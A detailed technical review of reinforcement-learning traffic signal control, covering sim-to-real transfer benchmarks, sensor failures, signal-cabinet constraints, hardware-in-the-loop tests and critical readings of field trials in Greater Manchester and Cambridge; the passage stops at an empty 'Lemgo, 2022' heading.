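Domain randomisation is the best-known way to prepare a policy for conditions that nobody can predict exactly. Before each training episode, the program draws new random values for the simulator's settings, such as how far the detectors reach or how often they fail. It looks for the policy with the best average return over all of these simulators:

best policy = the π that maximises the average, over random settings μ, of the return of π under μ

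The real street then becomes one more variation of the training conditions, and the method needs no data from it. However, the policy has to be a compromise. Behaviour that is ideal with working detectors may be bad with broken ones, so a controller that cannot distinguish the two cases has to use something in between.

Reconstruction instead trains a neural network to turn corrupted readings back into clean ones, and the controller acts on the estimate. In *Sim2Signal*, this left the smallest median gap of any method for faulty sensors. The next table shows average travel times in seconds, again for deep Q-learning, when random noise with a standard deviation of 10 corrupts the readings.

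| Network | No mitigation | Domain randomisation | Reconstruction | Max pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 1,448 | 135 | 151 | 130 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 43 | 85 | 53 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 486 | 143 | 215 | 105 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 602 | 685 | 455 | 397 |

Domain randomisation cut travel time by about 90% in Bullhead City but doubled it at the single Ingolstadt junction, where the unmodified controller had performed well. Max pressure beat both mitigated controllers on all four networks.

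Detectors also fail completely. The developers cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. In their tests, a failed detector registers an empty lane, so a controller may never give that lane a green. At the single Cologne junction, when each detector had a 50% chance of failing, the unmodified controller got cars through in 102 seconds on average. All six mitigation methods did worse, averaging 213 to 440 seconds.

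The published queue lengths for the same test are misleading. With domain randomisation, only 1,001 cars got through in the hour, compared with 1,784 for the unmodified controller, yet the reported average queue was 0 cars instead of 6. The queue figure apparently comes from the broken detectors, which miss the cars that the controller leaves waiting. Here queue length and travel time rank the methods in opposite orders, although the developers write that the two rankings agree. A city that judged a controller only by readings from its own detectors could be misled in the same way.

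### Trucks, rain and snow

To represent trucks and bad weather, the developers made SUMO's cars accelerate, brake and start more slowly, and also changed their length and spacing. In the ordinary setting, cars are 4.3 metres long, stand half a metre apart in a queue and keep a headway of 1 second. By the headway formula given earlier, a lane moving at 30 km/h then passes about 2,280 cars an hour. In all four truck and weather settings, cars are 5 metres long, stand 2.5 metres apart and keep a headway of 1.5 seconds. These changes alone lower the flow to 1,500 cars an hour, before counting the effect of slower acceleration.

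The longer cars and wider gaps are SUMO's defaults. The developers had apparently reduced both to make SUMO match CityFlow, and part of the loss they attribute to trucks and weather comes from restoring the defaults.

Grounded action transformation, a technique from robotics, uses data from the street to correct the simulator during training. It needs two learned models. The forward model f, trained on street data, predicts the state that would follow an action on the street. The inverse model h, trained on simulator data, finds the action that would produce that same state in the simulator. When the policy chooses action a in state s, the simulator carries out a different action:

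â = h( s, f(s, a) )

Suppose the policy chooses a green that would release five cars in the simulator but only three on a snowy street. The inverse model selects the simulated action that comes closest to releasing three, and the policy learns from that result. A robot can push slightly less hard, but a signal has only a few phases, so there may be no close match.

Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, pointed out that the two models are unreliable in situations they have not seen, and that a program often reaches such situations while exploring. Their version also estimates how uncertain the transformed action is, and the simulator carries out the original action instead if the uncertainty is at or above a threshold. The threshold is the average uncertainty in the previous round of training,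 so it adjusts as the models improve.

*Sim2Signal* reuses their four truck and weather settings. The plain version of the technique recovered almost nothing in the median case, while the version with the uncertainty check did about as well as the other three methods. One of those, domain randomisation, used no data from SUMO, while the others used 100 hours of it. But the developers chose random ranges wide enough to include the snow setting's headway and acceleration. Somebody preparing a controller for a real street would have to guess how wide to make them.

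At the single Tempe junction in snow, trips averaged 1,179 seconds without mitigation and between 214 and 247 seconds with it. Under a fixed-time plan with 30-second greens, trips took 221 seconds.

### Goals that the simulator cannot measure

For the reward gap, the developers scored controllers in SUMO on objectives that include carbon dioxide emissions, near-crashes and fairness between approaches. CityFlow cannot calculate emissions or near-crashes, so the controllers could not practise on them there. Because the two simulators then measure different things, the developers report regret instead of lost time:

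regret = score of a controller trained in SUMO on the true objective − score of the controller under test

The unmodified controllers had positive regret on every network. Only one of three mitigation methods reduced it. That method trains several short-lived controllers, each rewarded for a single quantity, and scores them on the true objective. It uses these scores to estimate the weight of each quantity, then retrains in CityFlow with those weights. It also keeps the original controller as a candidate and deploys whichever scores best, so it can never do worse than no mitigation. The other two methods lack that safeguard and did worse than no mitigation.

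The developers also had to fix one of their own objectives. It measured unfairness as the largest difference between approaches in the number of cars released so far, counting only approaches with waiting cars. If one approach has released 300 cars and another 120, the penalty is 180. In complete gridlock every approach has released almost nothing, so the penalty is close to zero, and a controller that jammed the junction scored better than a fair one. The developers added a penalty for waiting time, which is far larger in gridlock.

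### Single runs in a second simulator

Each result in *Sim2Signal* comes from a single training run, and every run used the same random seed. The "±" figures show the spread between the five best evaluations of that run, not between training runs. The two truck settings differ only in how long drivers take to start, 0.5 or 0.75 seconds. At the single Cologne junction, travel time under the unmodified deep Q-learning controller was 182 seconds with the shorter delay and 770 with the longer one, while snow, with much weaker acceleration, gave 304. The jump to 770 is more likely to have come from a chance difference in how the queues built up than from the extra quarter-second.

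Which detectors failed was also random. At the single junctions in Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, the unmodified deep Q-learning controller produced the same travel time with a 5% failure rate as with 20%, presumably because the same detectors failed in both tests.

Repeating every test with PressLight, a second controller, is a partial check on the results. After the best mitigation, the remaining gaps for the two controllers were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases. This supports the general pattern but leaves individual figures uncertain.

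The benchmark also has no pedestrians or lane closures, and except for a few combinations of sensor faults, it tests one kind of gap at a time, while a real street would have several at once. SUMO and CityFlow share a basic car-following rule, and the developers chose the size of every difference they introduced. The results can therefore show which methods fail even in a controlled test, but not how large the gap would be at a real junction.

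### Randomisation and meta-learning at a junction in Lemgo

Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, had already used a more detailed simulator in place of a real street, and they included pedestrians. They modelled a junction in Lemgo, Germany, with four streets and four crossings. They trained controllers in SUMO on a layout taken from a public map, then tested them in Vissim on a layout drawn by hand from satellite images.

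The domain randomisation varied the car-following rule, drivers' headways and speeds, vehicles' acceleration and length, and the amount of traffic, which ranged from 85% to 118% of normal. It also made the sensors miss up to 6% of cars. The ranges were narrow. Headways, for instance, stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, while the later benchmark used 1.5 seconds for trucks and weather.

They also tried meta-learning, which trains a controller to adapt quickly. Each randomised simulator i is a separate task with its own loss Lᵢ, a number that measures how badly the controller does there. Starting from network weights θ, the program takes a small training step on each task, and then looks for the starting weights that do best after such a step:

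θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), with θ chosen to minimise Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here α is the step size. In principle, the controller can then adjust to the street after a few hours of experience there. The table shows averages over three levels of sensor noise in Vissim, with five one-hour runs at each level.

| Controller | Queue (metres) | Longest vehicle wait per lane (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 13.7 | 206 | 3.5 |
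| Domain randomisation | 10.0 | 137 | 3.4 |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 | 98 | 4.9 |
| Meta-learning after 5 more hours of training | 9.5 | 101 | 4.7 |

Both methods helped vehicles considerably. Meta-learning did so partly by making pedestrians wait about 40% longer, although that was only 1.4 seconds. Five hours of extra training in Vissim, meant to be meta-learning's advantage, brought no overall gain. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that noisy rewards were the cause. In SUMO the program can calculate its reward from the true traffic, but afterwards it has only the sensors. Because meta-learning is designed to respond strongly to a few updates, it also responds strongly to wrong ones. It was fragile in training too, and learned nothing until Müller and Sabatelli halved the episode length.

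They argue that a policy that transfers to Vissim would very probably do similarly well on the street, because Vissim is among the most realistic simulators. But they left Vissim's driver settings at their defaults instead of fitting them to Lemgo. Training in Vissim was too slow, so they had no Vissim-trained controller to compare with the transferred ones and could not measure how much of the performance gap remained. They also did not compare the learned controllers with max pressure or an actuated signal, either of which might have performed as well.

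### Traffic that changes

Demand also differs from the training data, since traffic varies with the hour and season, and a new school or shop can change it permanently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tests this by changing where drivers come from and where they go. The researchers trained one controller on a single pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. They tested both on patterns that neither had seen, and re-optimised the actuated baseline for each of those patterns. They measured the difference between two patterns with an index from image comparison, which runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1.

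On pattern D, which differs from A by 0.60, the controller trained only on A delayed eastbound traffic going straight or turning left longer than the actuated signal did. The controller trained on three patterns still beat the actuated signal for most movements. On pattern E, which differs from A by 0.22, both learned controllers did well. Training on three patterns made performance on pattern A only slightly worse, but the controller needed about 1,250 episodes to settle instead of 500.

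The controller trained on three patterns had an easier test than the other controller, because pattern D differs from B by only 0.35. On pattern D, it did slightly worse than the actuated signal for the northbound and southbound left turns, which carry only 60 cars an hour each. The researchers explain that the reward counts total delay, so small streams may get less priority.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* changes the volume of traffic instead. It measures each controller's capacity region, the set of traffic levels at which the controller keeps queues from growing without limit. Outside that region, comparing average travel times is of little use because they keep rising for as long as the simulation runs. The researchers trained three kinds of RL controller on a street with three junctions, with 700 cars an hour arriving from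 every direction, which is close to the most that max pressure could handle there. All three then stayed stable over a much larger set of traffic levels than max pressure did.

Max pressure did worst when traffic along the main street was heavy, since those drivers pass through all three junctions. Varaiya's proof that the rule keeps queues bounded assumes idealised roads, so it does not cover this case.

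One of the three designs uses the same policy at every junction, so the researchers could apply it to a street of 13 junctions without retraining. With the junctions 700 metres apart, 57% of the drivers going along the street got through without stopping. At a single junction, 93% got through without stopping. If each junction had stopped drivers independently, only about 39% would have passed all 13 without stopping.

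Training at one traffic level was enough in the 2026 corridor study, but training on one traffic pattern was not enough in the other, probably because the 2026 test was easier. Its corridor has two phases, no turning traffic and the same drivers throughout, so only the volumes on the two kinds of street can change. A controller passes if its queues stay bounded, which is much easier than beating an actuated signal that an engineer has just re-optimised for the new traffic.

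## Connecting a learned controller to real signal hardware

In most simulations, a policy changes the lights directly. On a real street, even a policy that copes with unfamiliar traffic can only send requests to the signal controller. The controller is an industrial computer in a roadside cabinet, and it follows its own timing rules.

### From detector to lamp

*MDRC* (2026), which proposes a way to recover from corrupted sensor readings, describes the whole chain from sensors to signal controller at one city junction. Radars detect vehicles, and a small roadside computer sends the readings over a fibre link to a central server. The server repairs the readings, estimates the traffic state and returns a recommended phase. The roadside computer then checks that the phase exists and that the timing rules allow it before passing the request to a commercial cabinet controller. That controller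 also applies its own phase and timing rules.

American cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, which is separate from the controller and monitors the power going to the lamps. If conflicting greens come on together, it switches the junction to flashing signals, whatever caused the fault. It does not react to bad timing, so a policy can cause long queues without triggering it.

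If a radar, the fibre link or the server fails, the signal controller stops receiving reliable requests from the policy. It then needs a fixed-time or actuated plan to return to, and that plan has to be stored in the cabinet because the fault may have disabled the computer that runs the policy.

### Clearance times, pedestrian intervals and rings

The cabinet's rules set a minimum green, a maximum green, a yellow, and an all-red period so that cars that entered late can leave the junction. In *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) set these to 3, 20, 3 and 2 seconds on a test bench at Vanderbilt University. Pedestrians usually need a longer green, because the green beside them must last through both the walk signal and the clearance interval, when people already on the crossing can finish.

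In the two-ring scheme described earlier, American controllers number the movements 1 to 4 in one ring and 5 to 8 in the other. Usually 2 and 6 are the main street's straight-on movements, 4 and 8 are the side street's, and the odd numbers are left turns. Of the 16 possible pairs with one movement from each ring, only eight are safe. Movements 1 and 2 can each run with either 5 or 6, and movements 3 and 4 can each run with either 7 or 8. Both rings must therefore cross the barrier from one street to the other at the same time.

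Many learned controllers can choose any phase every ten seconds. Suppose one runs a junction where pedestrians get a 7-second walk signal and then 11 seconds to finish crossing a 13-metre road at 1.2 metres a second. When someone is crossing beside a green, it must last at least 18 seconds. Each change takes another 5 seconds, and requests that arrive during it are lost, as on the Vanderbilt bench.

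| Time | Policy's choice | In a simple simulator | On the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Main street straight on (2+6) | Green from 0 to 10 s | Green from 0 to 18 s |
| 10 s | Side street straight on (4+8) | Green from 15 to 20 s | Green from 23 to 41 s |
| 20 s | Main street left turns (1+5) | Green from 25 to 30 s | Request lost, because the lights are changing |
| 30 s | Main street straight on (2+6) | Green from 35 s | Green from 46 s at the earliest |

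In the first 40 seconds, the policy requests four greens, but the signals show only two, and left-turning drivers get none. In the simulator, the policy learned the value of each choice from queues that will never occur at this junction, and it gave side-street pedestrians 5 seconds to cross.

Training can include these rules. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, modelled both rings and let the time between decisions vary. The policy makes no decisions during a signal change or the minimum green that follows, then decides every second once the green can end. In a Vissim model of a real seven-junction street, travel time was 2% lower in the main coordinated direction and 24% lower in the secondary one than with the actuated timings used in the field. They reproduced those timings by running a commercial controller's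 software inside the simulation, which makes this a stronger baseline than most.

### Worn detectors and lost messages

In *The Real Deal*, Chen and colleagues group the obstacles to deployment into detection errors, unreliable communications, compliance and interpretability, and mixed road users. On detection, they cite a finding that 67% of RL papers named no data source. Wire loops are cheap, accurate and unaffected by weather, but they wear out, and cities often replace them with cameras or radar. Both are less accurate in bad weather, and cameras also do worse at night. Agencies place detection zones differently and collect data at different intervals, so the same queue can produce different readings in two cities.

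For Surtrac, the scheduling system from Pittsburgh, developers compared counts from upstream and stop-line detectors to correct queue estimates that looked too short. They tolerated estimates that looked too long, because the extra green time served as a buffer.

A policy that needs only simple measurements would be easier to install. One experiment that Chen and colleagues review found that occupancy and speed readings worked almost as well as exact vehicle positions. Another found that coarser measurements made a policy worse at handling sudden shifts in traffic. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *GuideLight* that traffic flow is the only measurement most cities can rely on. Flow is a count of passing cars, so it can be the same for a short queue and a very long one.

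Chen and colleagues report that bandwidth is rarely a concern, but that agencies complain of weak communication signals that lose or delay data. About 90% of American systems are hierarchical, with a traffic centre at the top and field units that each coordinate several junctions, but many multi-junction policies assume that neighbours exchange data directly. One design uses its neighbours' data from the previous step, so a slightly late message does no harm. A learned controller's requests also have to fit NTCIP 1202, the American message standard for signal controllers, which was written for actuated control.

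### Blocking forbidden choices

Compliance rules vary from place to place. The US federal manual leaves yellow and all-red times to engineering judgement, and states add their own policies. Two methods can enforce such rules on a neural policy. A safety layer checks each choice afterwards and replaces an illegal one. Action masking removes illegal choices beforehand. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) gives the mask for a minimum green:

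allowed phases = only the current phase, if τ < g_min; otherwise all phases

Here τ is how long the current green has lasted and g_min is the minimum green time. In a typical policy network, the program replaces the score of each forbidden phase with a large negative number, which makes that phase's probability practically zero.

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods in a SUMO model of the Lemgo junction. They represented the junction's signal rules as a graph of eight phases linked by the permitted changes, each allowed only at certain times. For example, a green with a pedestrian crossing must last at least 10 seconds, and traffic from the other street must wait through an all-red phase.

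They also found that the policy sometimes ended a green, went to all-red, then returned to the same green because more cars had arrived, which was legal but unsettling. A third version added rules to the mask to block such sequences. The table gives averages over the five controllers trained with each method.

| Method | Queue (metres) | Longest vehicle wait per lane (s) | Longest pedestrian wait per crossing (s) |
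|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 63.2 | 66.2 | 13.9 |
| Mask for safety rules | 51.7 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
| Mask for safety and odd sequences | 54.0 | 59.6 | 14.2 |

Two of the five safety-layer controllers got stuck on poor policies, with queues of about 75 metres, while all the masked ones learned well. Müller and Sabatelli attribute the difference to masked policies having fewer options to explore. But the policies masked only for safety also kept pedestrians waiting about 4 seconds longer. The reward gave pedestrian waiting a quarter of the weight of vehicle waiting. Masking illegal choices did not correct this, and the better-trained policies exploited it.

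Masking also leaves some conflicts with the cabinet. At the single Tempe junction in *Sim2Signal*, masking reduced forbidden requests to zero. The cabinet rules still cut off 22 to 45 greens an hour at their maximum length, compared with 102 without mitigation.

Müller and Sabatelli conclude that a masked policy needs no safety layer, and their proposed street design sends its choices straight to the unit that sets the lamp colours. This is safe only if the mask contains no mistakes. The Vanderbilt paper shows how such a mistake could arise. It describes a 1 in its table as marking two conflicting movements, but the printed table has a 1 for each of the eight compatible pairs. A program written from that description would block every safe pair and allow dangerous ones. The bench ran only compatible pairs, so the actual code presumably reads the table correctly, but a separate conflict monitor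 exists to catch this kind of error.

### Familiar cycles and readable policies

Jiang and colleagues changed the controller's actions to resemble those of existing systems. Their policy keeps four phases in a fixed order, and at each decision it lengthens a phase by 5 seconds, shortens it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. A mask keeps the cycle within its limits. During training, the policy learns to imitate the cycle lengths of SCATS, so that heavier traffic never leads to a shorter cycle. The reward includes queue length, which the simulator can measure, but the finished policy receives no queue data.

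Drivers would find cyclic signals familiar, but the policy cannot skip a phase when no vehicles are waiting for it, and it reacts slowly. The four phases together can lengthen the cycle by at most 20 seconds per decision, so going from a 72-second to a 144-second cycle takes four decisions. Jiang and colleagues justify the restriction partly by saying that most signal controllers support only cyclic plans. This depends on the equipment, since the Vanderbilt researchers got a controller built in 2021 to accept phases in any order.

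Engineers also want to know why a policy makes its choices. One remedy is to train a neural policy, then teach a simpler program to copy it and install the copy. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, use decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether more than six cars are queuing in a lane. The tree runs the simulated signals, the neural policy labels each situation with the choice it would have made, and a new tree trains on the collected examples. States where a bad choice costs more appear more often in the training data:

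weight of a state ∝ value of the best choice − value of the worst choice

In the earlier two-phase example, the Q-values were −66 and −69.5, so the weight would be their difference, 3.5. A state where choosing the wrong phase lowers the Q-value by 35 would count ten times as much. For neighbouring junctions, the method averages the values over the group so that the trees learn to handle situations where cooperation matters. In simulation, the method matched the best earlier ones with a fraction of the computing time.

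Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, use a language model to write a short formula that scores each phase:

score of a phase = f(traffic measurements) + β

The formula f is the same at every junction, and β is a constant for each phase at each junction. A checking step rejects formulas that fail to run, break down on extreme inputs or violate basic traffic principles, such as that a phase's score should not fall when more cars are waiting for it. The program then adjusts β so that the formula matches the neural policy's choices as often as possible. Xie and colleagues copied five neural methods in CityFlow. On average, the tailored formulas gave shorter trips than three of them, CoLight, MPLight and FRAP. They also beat a fourth, EcoLight, but only when the formula could pick any phase instead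 of just keeping the current one or moving to the next. An engineer can calculate the score by hand, but the formula can still carry over errors from the simulator used to train the neural policy.

### Buses, fire engines and people on foot

Only three of the 160 papers in the review that Chen and colleagues cite included vehicles other than private cars. Real signal cabinets have special routines for such vehicles. When a fire engine approaches, the cabinet can replace the running plan with a preset one, and the signals typically need several cycles to recover. A policy that had never trained on these interruptions would then take control with queues unlike those in its training.

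Many cities also let pedestrians start a few seconds before turning cars, so that drivers see them on the crossing. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no RL controller with this option. Surtrac, which does not use RL, already set its walk times from the predicted length of each phase. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* describes further pedestrian extensions for the Pittsburgh installation.

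Research on bus priority has often simplified the signals. *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2024) masks actions that would violate minimum or maximum green times, but it gives each junction only four phases. Opposing left turns must therefore start and end together, so the policy cannot end one early when its queue is empty.

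### Real controllers wired to simulated traffic

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real signal controller to a simulator. The simulated cars respond to the controller's actual signals, so the test includes its clearance times and message handling without putting anyone at risk.

MARLIN, the Toronto system, went through such a test before any street trial. According to slides by El-Tantawy and Abdulhai, an industrial computer ran the learned policy and sent NTCIP messages over Ethernet to the signal controller. An interface device connected the controller to the traffic simulator Paramics. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* (Abdulhai, Abdulazim and colleagues, 2015) describes a test using this kind of set-up, with a PEEK ATC-1000 controller and a model of one congested junction in Burlington, Ontario. Average delay fell by up to 20%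 compared with optimised, coordinated actuated signals.

The higher figure often associated with Burlington, 25%, comes from simulation. Abdelgawad, Abdulhai and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of self-learning adaptive traffic signal control on congested urban areas*, found savings of up to 25% in network delay across two groups of junctions in the city. According to the slides, junctions around Walkers Line did about as well acting independently as they did coordinating, while those around Guelph Line did much better when they coordinated. The 20% and 25% figures cover different areas, so the gap between them does not measure how much the hardware reduced the savings.

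The Vanderbilt-led test bench from May 2026 tested the connection rather than the traffic benefits. A laptop ran SUMO and a program that translated each signal choice into NTCIP messages for an Econolite Cobalt controller, in a cabinet without lamps. Zhang and colleagues call it the first such testbed for real-time phase control, although MARLIN had already operated a real controller externally, and MnDOT's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) describes a similar test of max pressure.

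On the Vanderbilt bench, processing a choice and sending it took 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds on average. In one logged command, the controller's reply arrived about 7.5 milliseconds later. A complete phase change took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds, including 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. Most of the extra 0.18 to 0.20 seconds came from the program checking the lights only every tenth of a second. The computing delay is therefore negligible next to the clearance time, but a city's communication links would add delays that a bench does not have.

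The program stopped sending commands and reading the lights if the controller failed to answer five times in a row, the requested phase did not appear within 10 seconds, or the simulation repeatedly ran slower than real time. It resumed only after a call to a recovery function. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but on a street the cabinet must return to its own plan. Zhang and colleagues announced tests with deliberate errors but published no results from them, so the bench provides little evidence about how the system handles failures. The bench also used only four of the eight pairs and a 3-second minimum green, which is too short for pedestrians.

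### The Econolite project

Carnegie Mellon researchers worked directly with the signal manufacturer Econolite. In their final report, *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Fang and Sadeh say that Econolite's products control more than two-thirds of American signalised junctions. The US Transportation Research Board lists the project as running from July 2022 to July 2023.

Fang and Sadeh's team built a SUMO model of 36 junctions in central Strongsville, Ohio, matched it to minute-by-minute vehicle counts in each lane, and refined it with advice from Econolite and Path Master. They compared the town's existing timings, a multi-junction RL method and a greedy rule for choosing the signal phase. Fang and Sadeh report that RL brought "meaningful improvements over the default scheme", but give no figures and do not say how RL compared with the greedy rule. They reported no test on an Econolite controller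 or on Strongsville's streets. Their next step was to convert the learned policies into decision trees that engineers could read.

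## Running a trial on live streets

Since 2020, some teams have gone further than the Econolite project and used learned controllers to run live junctions in Greater Manchester, Cambridge, Peterborough and Lemgo. They report journey time savings of 1% to 30%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how they measured journeys and which signals they compared their controllers with.

### How to measure a trial

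In a simulator, researchers can send the same cars through a junction under two controllers. On a street each journey happens only once, so they have to compare different journeys at different times. In the simplest design, they record journey times for a few weeks under the old signals, then for a few weeks under the new ones. Anything else that changes in the meantime, such as school holidays or roadworks, looks like an effect of the controller.

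The pandemic made this problem severe for the trials that began in 2020 and 2021. According to the Greater Cambridge Partnership's presentation *Smart Signals Pilot* (July 2021), daytime traffic in Cambridge had returned but the peaks were smaller than during the first lockdown. A controller switched on then would seem to shorten journeys compared with 2019, even if it did nothing useful.

The old signals may also be out of date. VivaCity, the British sensor company behind the trials in England, wrote in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30% over time because recalibration is manual and expensive. VivaCity was selling an alternative to SCOOT, but in workshops for Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), officials in five German towns confirmed that their own signal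 plans fit worse as traffic changes. If journeys took 40 seconds when engineers last adjusted the timings and now take 30% longer, or 52 seconds, recalibration alone would cut them by 23%. A trial against the neglected timings would include that reduction in the new controller's measured benefit.

Alternating the two controllers exposes both to holidays and roadworks, which removes that source of bias. Switching every hour gives many comparisons, but each controller inherits the other's queues, so researchers have to discard the first few minutes of data after every switch. Switching daily reduces this problem because queues usually clear overnight, but a month of weekdays gives each controller only about 11 days.

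The number of days matters more than the number of journeys. Ten thousand drivers on a rainy Tuesday all drive in the same rain, so together they show little more than what one rainy Tuesday was like. Suppose the average journey time at a junction varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ, whichever controller is running. The difference between two averages of n days each then has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). For a true saving of g seconds to be twice that error, each controller needs:

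n = 8σ² / g²

The table applies this to a 55-second journey with a σ of 5 seconds.

| True saving | Seconds saved | Days needed for each controller |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 7 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 662 |

These are minimum figures. With that many days, the measured saving would still fall below twice the error about half the time.

Comparing only hours with similar traffic reduces the noise, because much of the variation comes from the number of cars. But the count has to include every car that arrives, and detectors at the stop line count only those that leave. Suppose 1,700 cars arrive in an hour and the old controller can clear only 1,600, while the new one could clear them all. Matching by the stop-line count would pair this overloaded hour with an hour under the new controller when only 1,600 cars arrived, so the new controller would get easier traffic.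 Researchers also need to choose the hours before they look at the journey times, or they can keep only the pairs that favour their controller.

Cameras near the stop line miss cars queuing further back, so measured journeys can get shorter while real ones get longer. Starting the measurement several hundred metres away avoids this. It also helps to use separate detectors from those that feed the controller, because otherwise the same blind spots would affect both its decisions and its score. Ideally, someone other than the developer collects the data.

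### Greater Manchester, from 2020

VivaCity makes roadside cameras that count and classify road users. In a three-year project with the company Immense Simulations and Transport for Greater Manchester, the region's transport authority, it used data from these cameras to calibrate a microscopic simulation of the streets. It used RL to train a policy in that simulation, then ran the policy on live camera data.

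Traffic Technology Today reported in November 2020 that the system first ran a real junction early that year. By September 2020 it was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford at once. The project planned to reach 20 junctions by the end of 2021. During 2021 a single policy controlled five junctions along a main road on the border between Manchester and Salford. VivaCity added automatic alerts for faults and poor performance so the system could run without constant supervision. At the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, VivaCity ran an A/B test in which two controllers took turns, with the learned policy in charge from 7am to 7pm.

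In its 2021 account for Highways News, VivaCity reported 45% less average waiting than with actuated signals in a simulation of six junctions. On the street, early results showed average journey times 30% shorter on key routes while the policy was in control. For a single junction, VivaCity (2022) reported that journeys averaged 43 seconds under the learned controller and 55 seconds under the existing one. It gives this as a 23% reduction, though the rounded averages give 22%.

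The 45%, 30% and 23% figures measure different things, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the gain shrank as the controller met real conditions. The 45% is a cut in waiting, which is only part of a journey. Suppose that 27 of the 55 seconds were waiting and 28 were driving. Cutting the waiting by 45% would save 12 seconds and bring the journey down to 43, the published result. The 45% in simulation and the 23% on the street could therefore describe the same improvement. They could also differ for many other reasons. The simulation covered six junctions and the street result covers one, and the simulation's baseline was actuated control, while the street baseline was whatever system the junction already had.

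The number of journeys is a separate reason for doubt. VivaCity recorded 103,525 journeys under the existing signals and 57,660 under its own controller. If the two also ran at different times of day, their average journey times are not comparable. Suppose a journey takes 70 seconds in the peaks and 40 seconds at other times, whichever controller is running. If half the journeys under the existing signals were in the peaks, but only a tenth of those under the learned controller, the averages would be exactly 55 and 43 seconds. An A/B test that alternated evenly would prevent such an extreme imbalance. But VivaCity's announcement gives no breakdown by hour, and the company wrote that it was still working on performance across the whole day and at different levels of demand.

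VivaCity supplied the controller and published the results without an outside check. A few well-balanced weeks would be enough to confirm a saving as large as 12 seconds. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a digital programme led by Cambridgeshire's county council, says the junction was in Salford and the result dates from 2021. It also says the Greater Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years.

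### Cambridge, 2021–2022

The Greater Cambridge Partnership, which runs transport projects in and around the city, approved a trial in December 2020 and chose VivaCity by open tender. The trial covered four junctions. The three around Hills Road normally ran under SCOOT, and the fourth, the Robin Hood junction at the edge of the city, ran under MOVA.

In its July 2021 presentation, the Greater Cambridge Partnership said it would measure journey times for general traffic and buses, waiting times for pedestrians, and waiting and green times for cyclists. The first junction had switched to VivaCity's system on 7 July, but ran Max Occupancy, a simpler algorithm that does not use AI. The partnership expected the learned controller to take over there in August or September, and at the Robin Hood junction in November, after three months of data collection and simulation.

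A simple algorithm run on the same sensors is a valuable extra baseline. If the simple and learned controllers beat the old signals by the same amount, the gain comes from better detection, not from learning. The summary of VivaCity's results lists comparisons with actuated control, MOVA and SCOOT, but gives no separate result for Max Occupancy.

Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the learned controller handled vehicle congestion as well as the existing MOVA system, and VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, called its journey times similar to those of "a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system". VivaCity's summary gives the saving as 1%. If Cambridge journey times varied between days as much as in the example above, detecting a 1% saving would take 662 days with each controller. The partnership had planned a 12-month trial, so a 1% saving is hard to distinguish from zero.

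VivaCity reported a 23% gain in Salford but almost none in Cambridge, probably because engineers had recently recalibrated the MOVA system that served as the baseline in Cambridge. In the Vissim experiments described earlier, the learned controllers' lead over MOVA was also smallest where MOVA was best tuned. But the two sites also differ in layout and traffic, and VivaCity kept changing its controller, so two results can't confirm this explanation.

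Pedestrians gained more, waiting 30% less when the system gave them priority based on how many were waiting. This reduction depends on a decision to favour pedestrians and on cameras that can count them, so a rule-based controller with the same cameras might achieve much of it. VivaCity's summary does not include the effect on drivers during those periods.

The partnership had scheduled a final performance report for June 2022, and an outside evaluator compared the learned controller with MOVA. In its report on a talk about that evaluation, VivaCity lists three key findings, all about the sensors, including that they were as accurate as wire loops by day and night. According to the summaries from VivaCity and Connecting Cambridgeshire, the controller matched MOVA on journey times, but neither summary gives the days, traffic levels or statistical uncertainty behind that result.

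In 2021 the partnership said that if the trial succeeded, it would consider investing further in AI signals. The network of VivaCity sensors that the councils set up in 2022 was for monitoring traffic, and a purchasing arrangement lets other local bodies buy the sensors. Connecting Cambridgeshire also mentions a trial at one junction in Peterborough, but gives no result.

VivaCity offered the learned controller to interested councils through an early-adopter programme. But its *Smart Signal Control* entry in G-Cloud 14, the British government's catalogue for public buyers, describes sensors that detect road users and pass the information to a city's existing control system. The listed features include wider detection zones and integration with local signal controllers, but no learned policy. On this evidence, VivaCity's main product for traffic signals is detection.

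### Lemgo, 2022

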